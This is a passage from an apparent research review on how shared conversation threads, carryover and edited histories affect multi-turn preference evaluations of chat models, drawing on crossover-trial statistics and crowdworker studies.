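The benefit shrinks if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge of the first pair picks the flawed reply 20% of the time when exactly one reply is sound, the next history is flawed with probability 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.098 after a clean history and 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.388 after a flawed one. In the long run, 13.8% of histories are flawed, about the same as with A alone. Once the judge's error rate exceeds 21%, the shared history is flawed more often than A's own.

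A judge can also choose accurately between current replies but harm the conversation, such as by preferring the speech for Dana to the clarifying question. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports a similar problem in five-turn conversations with simulated users. A system that optimised each reply separately gave answers that were acceptable individually but made the whole conversation worse. In such cases the preferred reply improves the history only by the standard of the latest vote. A model could then win every vote while making its own next turn harder, so even the guarantee for a model that is better after every kind of history fails.

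### Comparing only conversations that took the same path

Comparing later turns only among conversations that began the same way, such as those with a sound first reply, does not reliably correct for path dependence. The models' replies partly determine which conversations are selected, so the selection can create a difference where none exists.

Suppose two models, A and B, hold separate conversations in which half the requests are easy and half are hard. A's first reply is sound 90% of the time on both kinds. B's is sound 90% of the time on easy requests but 30% on hard ones. On the second turn, both models give sound replies to 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, regardless of what happened on the first turn, so each averages 70%.

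Suppose we keep only the conversations with a sound first reply. Half of A's are still about hard requests, so A's second-turn average stays at 70%. B failed on most of its hard requests in the first turn, so only a quarter of its remaining conversations are about hard requests, and its average is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. B therefore looks ten points better on a turn where the models are identical.

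Medical statisticians know this mistake well. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* describes a trial in which an aggressive treatment prevents some cases of kidney failure but changes nobody's risk of a heart attack. Among patients who develop kidney failure, the heart-attack rate differs by six percentage points between the two treatments, because different kinds of patients develop kidney failure under each one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing cases with the same value of a variable measured after treatment generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged.

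In a shared thread, the same problem arises when an analyst separates the votes that follow A's replies from those that follow B's. With the figures above and a judge who prefers sound replies, A wins the first vote on half of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones. Hard requests make up 62% of the conversations that continue from A's reply, but 29% of those that continue from B's. If A also has a bigger lead on hard requests in later turns, A will seem to do better after its own replies than after B's, even if neither model is affected by who wrote the history. A fixed-history test avoids this because the history is chosen before either model under test has replied. Users who leave early or choose when to vote select conversations in the same way.

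### Carryover

Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes both treatments. One group takes A and then B, and the other takes B and then A. Comparing each patient with herself removes the differences between patients, so these trials need fewer people. But the first treatment may still be acting during the second period, which researchers call carryover.

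Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, shows how much it distorts the result. Let τ be A's true advantage over B, π the difference between the two periods, and λA and λB what each treatment adds to the following period. In the group that starts with A, the first result minus the second is on average π + τ − λA. In the group that starts with B, it is π − τ − λB. Half the difference between these is the usual estimate of A's advantage:

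½[(π + τ − λA) − (π − τ − λB)] = τ − ½(λA − λB).

If A is really ten points better than B but leaves patients four points better prepared for the next treatment than B does, the estimated difference is eight points. Equal carryover from both treatments cancels out. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) shows that carryover in the opposite direction makes the usual estimate too large, which can lead to more false positives.

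This formula applies most directly when one person holds a separate conversation with each model, as in the health study by Sayres and colleagues. In a shared thread, a good reply from A also improves the history that B responds to, so B gets part of the credit. But a vote decides which model's reply carries over, whereas a crossover trial sets the order of treatments in advance. The model that wins more votes therefore also has more influence on its rival's later replies.

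The standard remedies work poorly in conversations. Crossover trials often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, to let the first drug leave the body. Starting a new conversation clears the history that the models read, but not the user's memory. Koner likewise notes that a gap removes the drug but not any change it made to the patient's behaviour. He also warns against crossover trials for treatments that substantially change the patient's starting condition, such as surgery that cures the disease. In a shared thread, every reply changes the starting point of the next turn.

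Another remedy is to analyse only the first period, before anything can carry over. For chat models this means using only first-turn votes, which don't measure how a model handles its own earlier mistakes. It is also unsafe to test for carryover and discard later turns only if the test finds some. Koner describes simulations in which this two-stage procedure produced too many false positives even when there was no carryover. The preliminary test also has little power, so it often misses carryover.

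Carryover occurs in switchback experiments, where an online platform alternates a whole system, such as a ride-hailing service, between two algorithms. Glynn and colleagues explain that each algorithm starts with the drivers where the other left them. In simulations in *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), an estimator that allowed for only one period of carryover became more biased as the effects became more persistent. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) adds that carryover in such systems may never vanish completely.

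In the two-state example, persistence is the difference between a model's failure rates after flawed and clean histories. For A in the reversal it is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so on A's own path 70% of a mistake's effect carries over from each turn to the next, and 24% is left after four turns. For B it is 0.05, so a mistake has almost no effect two turns later. Ignoring the turns before the last one would be reasonable for B but not for A.

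### When a shared thread is the right choice

The shared-thread score is still a valid measure of the next reply in a mixed conversation, which is sometimes what the evaluator wants to know. For example, a company's product may show users two replies and continue with the one they choose. If the test uses the same models, users and rule as the product, d is the mix of histories that users will meet, and own-path performance is less relevant because no model will work alone.

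Routing is the most common case. A router is software that picks a model for each message, aiming for a good conversation that several models write together. Separate conversations would not show how well one model takes over from another. *MultiTurnRoute* scores each model on its predicted quality minus a weighted cost, then adds the chosen model's reply to the history. Earlier choices also affect cost, because a provider may charge only a tenth of the normal price for text that a model has already processed. Staying with an expensive model can therefore be cheaper than switching to one with a lower list price. In tests on real conversations, this method cut the cost of matching the strongest model's quality by up to 20.3% compared with the best rival router.

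Even so, a router that always picks the reply people prefer now may not produce the best conversation. In *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each conversation a checklist of what the user wants done and reward each reply for the progress it makes. The rewards add up to the final checklist score, but a reply that makes little progress can lead to more later, as B's clarifying question does. Their system, DialRouter, uses a simulated user to explore how the conversation might develop after each choice. It completed more tasks than routers that look only at the current turn. The researchers note that choosing for the current turn and planning ahead coincide only if the user's later messages don't depend on the earlier conversation.

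An evaluator can account for later turns while still comparing replies to the same history. Gao and colleagues start from one history, generate two replies, let the model finish the conversation after each, and compare the final scores. On average, the difference in scores equals the long-term value of choosing one reply over the other. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) similarly uses preferences between whole conversations, on the grounds that only a full conversation shows whether it reached its goal. In their per-turn study, Smith and colleagues avoided generating the later turns by asking workers which reply they would prefer "in a long conversation", but this requires workers to imagine those turns.

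The value of a reply also depends on who continues the conversation. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for AI agents whose actions a person or another model can review. Even with the same history, the benefit of reviewing one action may depend on whether later actions are also reviewed. For the same reason, B's question may be worth more if B will write the card than if A will.

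The test also has to reproduce the router's mistakes. A router usually predicts which model will do better without seeing both replies, so it will sometimes keep a reply that a person comparing them would have rejected. Its conversation histories will therefore contain more flaws than those from a test where people choose. In the reversal example, A would be given more of the histories it handles badly, and its lead could disappear once the router was in use.

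## Experiments that change the history

The worked examples in the previous section used invented figures for how much a flawed reply harms the next one. Researchers can measure the real effect by changing a model's earlier replies, keeping the user's messages the same, and checking whether the model's next reply gets better or worse.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

Much of this work uses sharded simulation, which Laban and Hayashi (2025) developed in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that software can score and cut each instruction into pieces, or shards. One maths problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers in later turns. A language model plays the user, and at each turn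 it chooses the shard that fits best and rewords it. The model under test can answer, ask a question or hedge. The conversation ends when it answers correctly or the user runs out of shards.

Laban and Hayashi gave 15 models 600 instructions from six kinds of task, either whole or in pieces over several turns, and ran each ten times. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from full instructions and 46% from pieces. Splitting the instructions also reworded them, but the rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95.1% of their score on the full instructions. Scores fell even when an instruction was split into only two pieces.

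Across the ten runs of each instruction, a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So a model that fails a sharded task can often succeed on another attempt. This complicates every experiment that edits a failed conversation and reruns it, since the new attempt might have succeeded without the edit.

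Sharding spreads the request over many messages, omits a restatement at the end, and leaves the model's own early guesses in the history. When Laban and Hayashi added a final message repeating every piece of the request, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when it got full instructions. The early guesses may account for the remaining gap, but testing this requires an experiment that removes them.

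### Replacing all the earlier replies

Li and colleagues ran that experiment on 627 sharded instructions from the same six task families: function calls, code, database queries, maths, table captions and summaries. They tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Sharding lowered the models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took each finished conversation, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again.

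Removing the models' own words from the history raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of the 0.186 that the five models lost on average from sharding.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Function-call scores rose by 0.223, but code scores fell by 0.133, and DeepSeek's scores across all tasks fell by 0.149. On pass/fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these switches would have happened on a second attempt even without the replacement.

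Shortening the history might have raised scores regardless of its content. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the length-matched ones by 0.068. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length, although equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts.

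The placeholder itself can lower a model's score. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and a question about it, then supplied clues one per turn in a fixed order. Deleting the earlier replies raised the final scores of all six models tested this way, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Replacing those replies with "Noted." raised the scores of only four. Kimi-VL-A3B gained 6.3 points when its replies were deleted, but fell from 20.8% to 7.9% when they were replaced. DeepSeek's loss in the other experiment could likewise be partly a reaction to a history that shows "Acknowledged" as its only reply.

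### Replacing one reply at a time

To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues also replaced them one at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. After each replacement, they replayed the user's remaining messages and had the model regenerate its later replies. They tested about six positions in each of 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse with the pieces than with the full instruction.

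Replacing a reply helped at one or more positions in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). In 100 of those 151, it helped at more than one position. Averaged over conversations, replacing the reply helped at 31.5% of positions, made no measurable difference at 57.6% and made the result worse at 10.8%. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to whether replacing it helped.

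The 63.7% needs careful reading because Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly. Of the 237 conversations, 157 were on pass-or-fail tasks and started from a score of zero, so an edit could only raise the score or leave it unchanged. All the harmful edits must come from the other 80 conversations, where on average edits at nearly a third of the positions were harmful, counting even tiny drops in score.

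Trying six positions also gives each conversation six chances to improve. If editing a reply had no effect but each new attempt had a 15% chance of success, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed 62% of the time (1 − 0.85⁶), which is nearly the reported figure.

Li and colleagues therefore ran a control on 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations. For each edit, they also replayed the conversation from the same point with the original reply left in place. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average, with a confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 such pairs, the edited version did better in 57, worse in 35 and equally well in 127. The edits therefore helped on average, but they did harm more often than the first analysis suggests. Replacing all the earlier replies in these 40 conversations had a much larger effect, raising the final score by 0.358 compared with rewriting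 the last reply from the original history. That figure also comes from conversations picked for failure, so it is weak evidence about conversations in general.

The same edit doesn't always have the same effect. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential edits three times each, 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

The user cannot react in these replays, but this matters less for sharded tasks because the user's messages contain everything needed for the answer. For the same reason, sharded tasks are a favourable case for removing the model's replies, whereas in other conversations people often ask for changes to something the model has written.

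*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into a model's record of its earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Setting the error rate this way avoids selecting failures. Accuracy fell as the error rate rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of mistakes, at least when they answered without a separate reasoning step. In the two-state example, the drop in accuracy corresponds to a higher chance of a flawed reply after a flawed history.

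### Leaving replies out of real conversations

Real users often refer to earlier replies, so the results from sharded tasks may not apply to their conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* cut down the histories of 350 real conversations, each five to ten turns long, and used four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2.

One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies worked about as well as the full replies, or better, for three of the four models. Leaving the replies out lowered quality modestly, and removing the user's earlier messages too lowered it much more. These results fit the kinds of messages users sent. GPT-5 classed 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that needed no history. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often act on from the user's messages alone. The remaining 33.1% were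 follow-ups without such detail.

Keeping the replies also caused errors. In one conversation, the user asked for code using UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead, and the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the UMAP code. A second language model flagged such carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared, so long histories alone didn't cause these errors. But a mistake can't carry over from a reply that has been removed, and some of the flagged replies might not have had the error on a second attempt even with the original history.

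*TurnWise* compares a model's replies in conversation with its own replies to single messages. The final message in each conversation makes sense alone, and the earlier user messages are separate requests on related topics. GPT-4, an older model, wrote all the earlier replies. Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, where its replies won 53.2% of comparisons with its single-message replies. The figure was 47.6% for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B.

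These losses barely changed how the models compared. *TurnWise* also scored both kinds of answer against a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, with a correction for length. The ten models ranked in nearly the same order on both. Two neighbouring pairs swapped, and the models in each pair were never more than two points apart. A general weakness in conversation can therefore lower every model's score without changing which models rank higher.

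The benchmark's paper also reports a test that replaced GPT-4's replies in the history with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which moved scores by no more than two points. The test covered only versions of one small model, Olmo 3 7B. The last message never depended on the earlier replies, so the test also left out requests to revise an earlier draft, where a bad draft matters most.

### Continuing another model's conversation

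In a shared thread, a model often has to continue from a rival's reply. Models also had to do this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, which used logged conversations with replies from stronger models such as GPT-4. Two of the four models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did slightly better with those replies in the history than without them. When the history contained their own replies instead, both did better with the replies removed.

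Software agents show a similar asymmetry. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had one model start repairing a program and another finish. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% of the tasks by itself, but only 69.2% when it took over from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Withholding Haiku's record of its work while keeping its changes to the files raised Opus's success rate to 72.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse when it took over from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, and withholding the record raised its success rate from 67.5% to 79.7%.

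The weaker models benefited from the opposite handover. Haiku solved 65.6% of a second set of tasks when it continued from Opus, compared with 54.6% alone, and lost much of that gain without Opus's record. An agent's record is longer and more technical than a chat, so the size of these effects may not transfer to chats. But their direction agrees with the theory that sharing a history can bring a strong and a weak model closer together.

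Sharing a history also makes models sound alike. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol write the first four replies of a conversation before another model took over, with all the user's messages written in advance. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing then judged the new model's first reply. It gave the first model odds several hundred times higher than when the new model had written the whole conversation, and the shift was nearly as large six turns later. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Sonnet, the classifier's success in spotting the change fell from 87% to 54%.

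The new models copied style more than wording. When Tian rewrote the history in the style of a third model, their replies became more like that model's. Nobody voted on these replies, so the effect on preferences is unknown. But if people choose replies partly for their tone or layout, a shared thread will hide some of the differences between models that they would notice in separate conversations.

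### How much a comparison can change

Khraishi and colleagues came closest to testing shared threads directly. They took 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks and paired nine models in every combination, with one model writing the early replies and the other writing the last. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, the user adds requirements over three turns, such as a length limit or a keyword, and the model succeeds if its final reply meets all of them.

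When another model had written the conversation history, a model's success rate on Multi-IF changed by between −8 and +13 percentage points compared with continuing from its own replies. On CoQA, the change was at most about four or five points. The effect was statistically significant for about a quarter of the 72 handovers on Multi-IF and 22% of those on CoQA, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

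Their results include every model's score after every history, so they also show how a comparison would change. These are four of the 36 possible pairs on Multi-IF, chosen to show the range:

| Models compared | Each after its own replies | Both after the first model's replies | Both after the second model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano | 46.5% and 33.3% | 46.5% and 46.5% | 42.9% and 33.3% |
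| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano | 42.9% and 33.3% | 42.9% and 42.9% | 35.4% and 33.3% |
| GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.4% and 42.9% | 43.4% and 38.4% | 47.5% and 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-nano | 39.9% and 33.3% | 39.9% and 43.9% | 39.9% and 33.3% |

Haiku leads GPT-5-nano by almost ten points when each continues from its own replies, but by no more than about two when they share a history. As in the first worked example, no mix of the two shared histories would reproduce the larger gap. For GPT-5-mini and Haiku, sharing a history instead widens the gap, from nearly zero to about five points. DeepSeek beats GPT-5-nano when each continues from its own replies, but loses when both continue from DeepSeek's.

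The leader depends on who wrote the history in five of the 36 pairs, never by a margin of more than eight points. Each score is uncertain by about seven points in either direction, so the individual reversals could be noise. The pattern is more consistent for GPT-5-nano, which has the lowest own-path score of the nine models. Averaging over the two shared histories improves its position against all eight other models. Part of that gain may come from the other models' early replies, however, because the Multi-IF score also reflects how well those replies met the first requirements.

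Much of a history's effect is the same for every model that reads it. Khraishi and colleagues found that two numbers per model explained about 70% of the variation between handovers: how much its replies help or harm other models, and how much it gains or loses from reading replies it didn't write. A vote changes only when the two models being compared respond differently to the same history.

Such differences can be very large when the history contains a clear mistake. Suresh and colleagues planted an answer in the earlier replies and then asked for a final one. In unedited conversations, GPT-4.1 scored 48.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B 44.6%. After a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 scored 46.0%, while Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 15.7%. After a correct answer, GPT-4.1 rose to 59.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B to 92.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B's score changed more because it was far more likely to repeat the planted answer. Many edits in Turn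 Surgery had no effect, which suggests that few ordinary replies influence the next one this strongly. Still, a few turns with a clearly right or wrong early answer could decide which of these two models wins a comparison.

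## What crowdworker studies found

In the experiments on edited histories, software or another language model scored the answers, whereas crowdworkers, people paid for short online tasks, choose between two replies and then continue the conversation. Their votes show how comparison results vary with conversation length, but none of the studies below compared keeping the preferred reply in the conversation with keeping the rejected one.

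### The same models under two kinds of vote

Smith and colleagues tested the same pairs of models with per-turn and per-conversation judgement, so their study is the most direct comparison of the two methods. All four models are now outdated. They were versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI laboratory, and the largest had 2.7 billion parameters. Workers made small talk with them while playing a character described in two sentences.

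Workers compared the full BlenderBot with three other models: the same model without a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens long, a model with only 90 million parameters, and a model trained on Reddit posts with no further training on dialogue. The table gives the full BlenderBot's share of the votes when workers chose which reply or speaker they would prefer in a long conversation.

| What the rival lacked | Per-turn votes, turns 1 to 6 | Per-turn votes, turns 2 to 6 | Conversations in which it won most of turns 2 to 6 | Per-conversation votes |
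|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum reply length | 63% | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Size | 48% | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| Training on dialogue | 80% | 82% | 93% | 70% |

For length and size, the last two columns agree within sampling error. A typical per-turn comparison had only about 39 conversations, so the majority figures have a standard error of seven or eight points. For dialogue training, the columns differ by 23 points. Nearly half of that difference comes from how wins are counted, since crediting each conversation to the model that won most of its turns usually widens a lead.

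Smith and colleagues suggest that a reply that makes little sense is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation, but less obvious to someone reading it afterwards. When they asked which side sounded more human, the difference was even larger, with 93% per turn and 54% per conversation. In their written reasons, workers who chose the full BlenderBot used words like "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges", while those who chose the Reddit model often named a topic, such as Paris or a robot. Many votes were therefore about how well a reply fitted the history, which the continuation rule controls.

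The study can't show how much the rule mattered, because the two procedures differed in several ways at once. In the per-turn version, the person chatting was also the judge, and the Reddit model mostly continued from BlenderBot's replies. In the per-conversation version, an outside reader compared two chats, and each model had written its own side. Sharing a history narrowed the gap between a strong and a weak model in the first worked example, but here the gap was wider in the shared thread. The other differences may have outweighed the effect of sharing a history, or the Reddit model may have performed worse when continuing from BlenderBot's replies than from its own.

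### Why the lead grew after the greeting

The full BlenderBot did better in later turns than in the opening one. The first three rows below give its share of preference votes. The last row gives its unweighted average share across nine sets of votes, one for each of three questions (preference, humanness and interestingness) against each of three rivals.

| Rival lacked | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
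|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum reply length | 40% | 56% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 72% |
| Size | 26% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 62% |
| Training on dialogue | 70% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 89% |
| Average, all questions | 46% | 64% | 69% | 68% | 66% | 70% |

Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. Every conversation opened with "Hi!", so the first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which may reveal little about a model. Alternatively, a model's improvements may accumulate over the conversation and influence later votes. They also noticed that the full BlenderBot began its first reply with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the small one, which may be why it won only 26% of the votes on first replies.

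The averages fit the greetings explanation better. Most of the rise comes between the first and second turns, and it ends by the third, whereas a slow accumulation should have continued. But an effect of the history can also level off quickly. In the first worked example, a shared thread that starts clean has a 3% chance of a flawed history after one turn and only 4% in the long run.

Each percentage for a single turn is based on roughly 40 votes, so most of the movement after the second turn could be noise. More votes would not separate the explanations, because every conversation opened with the same greeting and kept the preferred reply at each turn. Later turns were therefore always both further from the greeting and preceded by more preferred replies. Opening with a real request, or keeping the rejected reply in half of the conversations, would have separated the two effects.

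In the same study, other workers each chatted with one model and marked its replies as good or not. On the question closest to preference, the Reddit model's share of good replies fell from 67% on the first turn to 46% on the sixth, while the full BlenderBot's went from 67% to 70%. The gap grew even though each model wrote its whole side of the conversation, so some of the rise in the pairwise votes would probably have happened without the continuation rule.

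### Early and late turns in a final judgement

Psychologists have long studied how people combine a series of impressions into one verdict. In a primacy effect, the early impressions count for more, and in a recency effect, the latest ones do. According to the literature that Smith and colleagues review, both can occur together, so that the middle impressions count least. Recency is stronger when people judge while the last items are still fresh, as crowdworkers do if they rate a conversation as soon as it ends.

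Smith and colleagues' evidence for recency in their own data, mentioned in the first section, is fairly weak. It comes from about 68 final ratings for each model and question, none of which was a choice between two models. The later replies may also have deserved more weight. A worker learns more about a chatbot from a contradiction on the sixth turn than from whether it said hello, so a careful judge with a perfect memory might produce the same pattern.

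If late turns count more, the result of a comparison can depend on when raters vote. Suppose model A writes the better reply on each of the first three turns and model B on each of the last three. Voting after every turn produces a tie, but a single vote at the end goes to B if raters weight late turns more heavily, or to A if they weight early turns more heavily. Giving late turns more weight would also make the final vote more sensitive to path dependence, because the last replies follow the longest conversation histories.

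### A lead that shrank

One model's lead over another doesn't always grow. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Clark and Smith, 2021) used a shared thread for writing stories, similar to the per-turn method of Smith and colleagues. A writer typed the opening sentence, and two models each suggested the next one based on the story so far. The writer picked a suggestion, edited it freely and added it to the story, then wrote another sentence alone. The story was finished after five rounds.

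In the first experiment, 105 writers compared suggestions from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with those from an older system called Fusion. They preferred GPT-2's in 66% of 525 choices, but its share fell from 76% in the first round to 70%, 63%, 63% and finally 57%. With 105 choices per round, a fall of 19 points is about three standard errors. In the second experiment, 103 writers compared two ways of sampling text from GPT-2. The more popular method's share fell from 58% to 49%, which is within the range of chance.

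Clark and Smith think repetition may explain GPT-2's decline. Only 53% of the words in its suggestions were distinct, compared with 75% for Fusion and 72% for the sentences people wrote. Repetitiveness doesn't hurt a model in the first round, because there is little to repeat. It only becomes noticeable once the story contains earlier suggestions, most of which GPT-2 had written. The votes don't show whether GPT-2 copied from the growing story or the writers got tired of its style.

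The continuation rule here also differs from the one in a chat. The winning suggestion entered the story only after the writer had repaired it, or even deleted and replaced it. Writers changed Fusion's suggestions more than GPT-2's, so they removed more of Fusion's faults before later rounds. In Dana's case, the user would have corrected the retirement jokes herself before either model read the speech again. Such a thread tests how models continue good text, but it barely tests how they recover from bad text.

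The length of the test also affects the result. After two rounds, GPT-2 would have averaged 73% instead of 66%, but in the chats with BlenderBot, stopping early would have lowered the leading model's score. A win rate should therefore be reported with the number of turns, even when the models and the continuation rule stay the same.

### Choosing every acceptable reply

Workers forced to choose between two replies must pick one to keep, even when both are good or both are bad. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) instead let workers tick every reply they found appropriate. The researchers compared four GPT-2-based models that differed in size or training dialogues, in conversations of at least ten turns.

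In one version, workers had to pick one reply, and the conversation continued from it. In the other two, they could also tick both replies or neither. If they ticked both, the software kept one at random. If they ticked neither, one version kept a random reply, while the other asked the worker to write a better one, which became the chatbot's turn.

When workers had to choose one reply, the baseline model won 61% to 62% of the votes against each of three rivals. When they could tick several, it still beat all three, and on turns where they ticked exactly one, it won 53% to 58%. Liu and colleagues warn that forced choices may exaggerate small differences. But each forced-choice figure rests on about 200 votes, so sampling error could also account for much of the gap between the forced-choice and single-tick results.

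Workers ticked exactly one reply on 80% to 90% of turns, so the preferred reply usually continued in all three versions. The two versions with ticking differed only when workers rejected both replies, which happened on 3% to 9% of turns. Their similar results suggest that the way ties are handled matters little, but they are weak evidence of what would happen under a very different continuation rule.

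Liu and colleagues noticed that the rule also led some paid workers to vote for a reply they didn't really like to avoid writing their own. In a sample of 33 replies that workers did write, about 55% were better than the models' replies.

Workers also favored the reply shown first, picking it 55% of the time and the other 49% (the figures exceed 100% because some ticked both). The software shuffled the order, so neither model gained an advantage on average. But a few replies must have entered the history just because they were shown first, so "keep the preferred reply" depends partly on luck.

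Liu and colleagues also looked for what they call cascading effects, where winning one turn helps a model win the next. They compared the overall win rates with how often workers chose the same model twice in a row. The gaps between models did not consistently grow, so they concluded that the turns could count as independent samples. Ties were an exception and seemed to cluster in the conversations of certain workers.

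This is the best evidence from crowdworkers that path dependence can be small in a shared thread, but each forced-choice comparison had only about 20 conversations. The check also tests whether it matters which model won the previous turn, but the quality of the surviving reply might matter more. If a flawed history hurts model A equally whichever model wrote it, the check could miss the effect.

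In Liu and colleagues' single-model conversations, workers found 94% of the smallest model's replies appropriate, compared with 87% for the baseline that beat it in the pairwise votes. This reversal is weak evidence that models rank differently when each continues its own conversation instead of a shared one, because there were only 12 or 13 conversations per model, and Liu and colleagues suspect that they failed to remove workers who approved everything. In the pairwise versions, they could identify and exclude workers who always picked the same position.

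### One history for all, or one each

*FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had five chatbots answer each message at once. The user picked the best reply, and all five continued from it, so they shared the same history. A chatbot got one point for each turn it won, and the points determined its rank in that conversation. TrueSkill, a rating system for games with many players, combined these ranks into an overall score. Twenty students tested five English and five Chinese systems this way.

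Ma and colleagues checked the results against separate conversations between each chatbot and a person, which measure own-path performance and were scored by other annotators. The five systems ranked in the same order in the shared thread as in these conversations, in both languages. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 97.7% for English and 98.6% for Chinese.

They then repeated the Chinese test with parallel threads. The correlation fell to 87.8%, and two of the ten pairs of systems switched order.

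Parallel threads preserve each model's own history, but a follow-up to one chatbot's reply may not fit the other four replies. Here, that mismatch seems to have been a bigger problem than making chatbots continue from a reply that wasn't their own.

Ma and colleagues call this damage "cascading bias". In the parallel version, the chatbot that won the first turn was significantly more likely to win later ones (p = 0.0016). Overall quality could explain part of that result, since a better chatbot would win both early and late. Still, the result is consistent with the study by Liu and colleagues, which used a shared thread and found no cascading.

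The close match between the shared thread and the separate conversations also fits the theory. A model that does better after every kind of history leads in both designs, and these five systems ranged from BlenderBot's smallest version to a model with 11 billion parameters. Models of similar quality that recover differently from mistakes would be a harder test. The loss from parallel threads also comes from a single rerun with five systems, and two swapped pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

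Two smaller experiments are relevant to study design. When Ma and colleagues limited their English conversations to one or two turns, the ranking no longer matched the one from full conversations, because some chatbots answered a single message well but did badly in longer conversations. In the other experiment, users could select several replies, and the conversation continued from one of them chosen at random. The ranking did not change, and the correlation with the separate conversations fell only from 97.7% to 94.6%.

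### A dialogue that votes could not steer

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a training exercise in which the user negotiates a software contract. At each of 23 turns, participants chose between a reply by a human scriptwriter and one by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The conversation continued the same way whatever they chose, so the study can show how much votes vary without any steering.

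The user's lines were scripted, so the next line was the same whichever reply a participant preferred. The model's prompt included the conversation so far and the user's next line, to help its replies fit in. The paper does not state whether the scriptwriter or the model wrote the earlier replies in that prompt. Either way, participants' preferences did not affect those replies, so this is close to a fixed-history test.

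Most participants preferred the human reply on 20 of the 23 turns. The share who preferred the model's reply ranged from 5% on turn 12 to 68% on turn 19, with no significant trend over the dialogue (p = 0.504). Each participant judged only half of the turns, so each percentage comes from about 19 people, but a 63-point range is much too wide to be sampling error alone. Preferences can swing widely from turn to turn even when votes don't affect the history, so a similar swing in a shared thread would not be evidence of path dependence.

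After the dialogue, participants rated every reply separately, and these ratings did change over time. The gap in overall quality moved in the scriptwriter's favour by 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points from the first turn to the last. Lu and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline in the model's replies. But if the human replies are the baseline in their regression, the coefficients show that ratings of the human replies rose by 0.027 points per turn while ratings of the model's stayed almost level.

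The preferences may differ from the ratings because a vote records which reply is better but not by how much. Once most people agree, a widening gap between the replies may leave the votes unchanged. The trend is also partly a comparison between different people, because one group judged the first 12 turns and another judged the last 11.

### Preference datasets that steer the conversation

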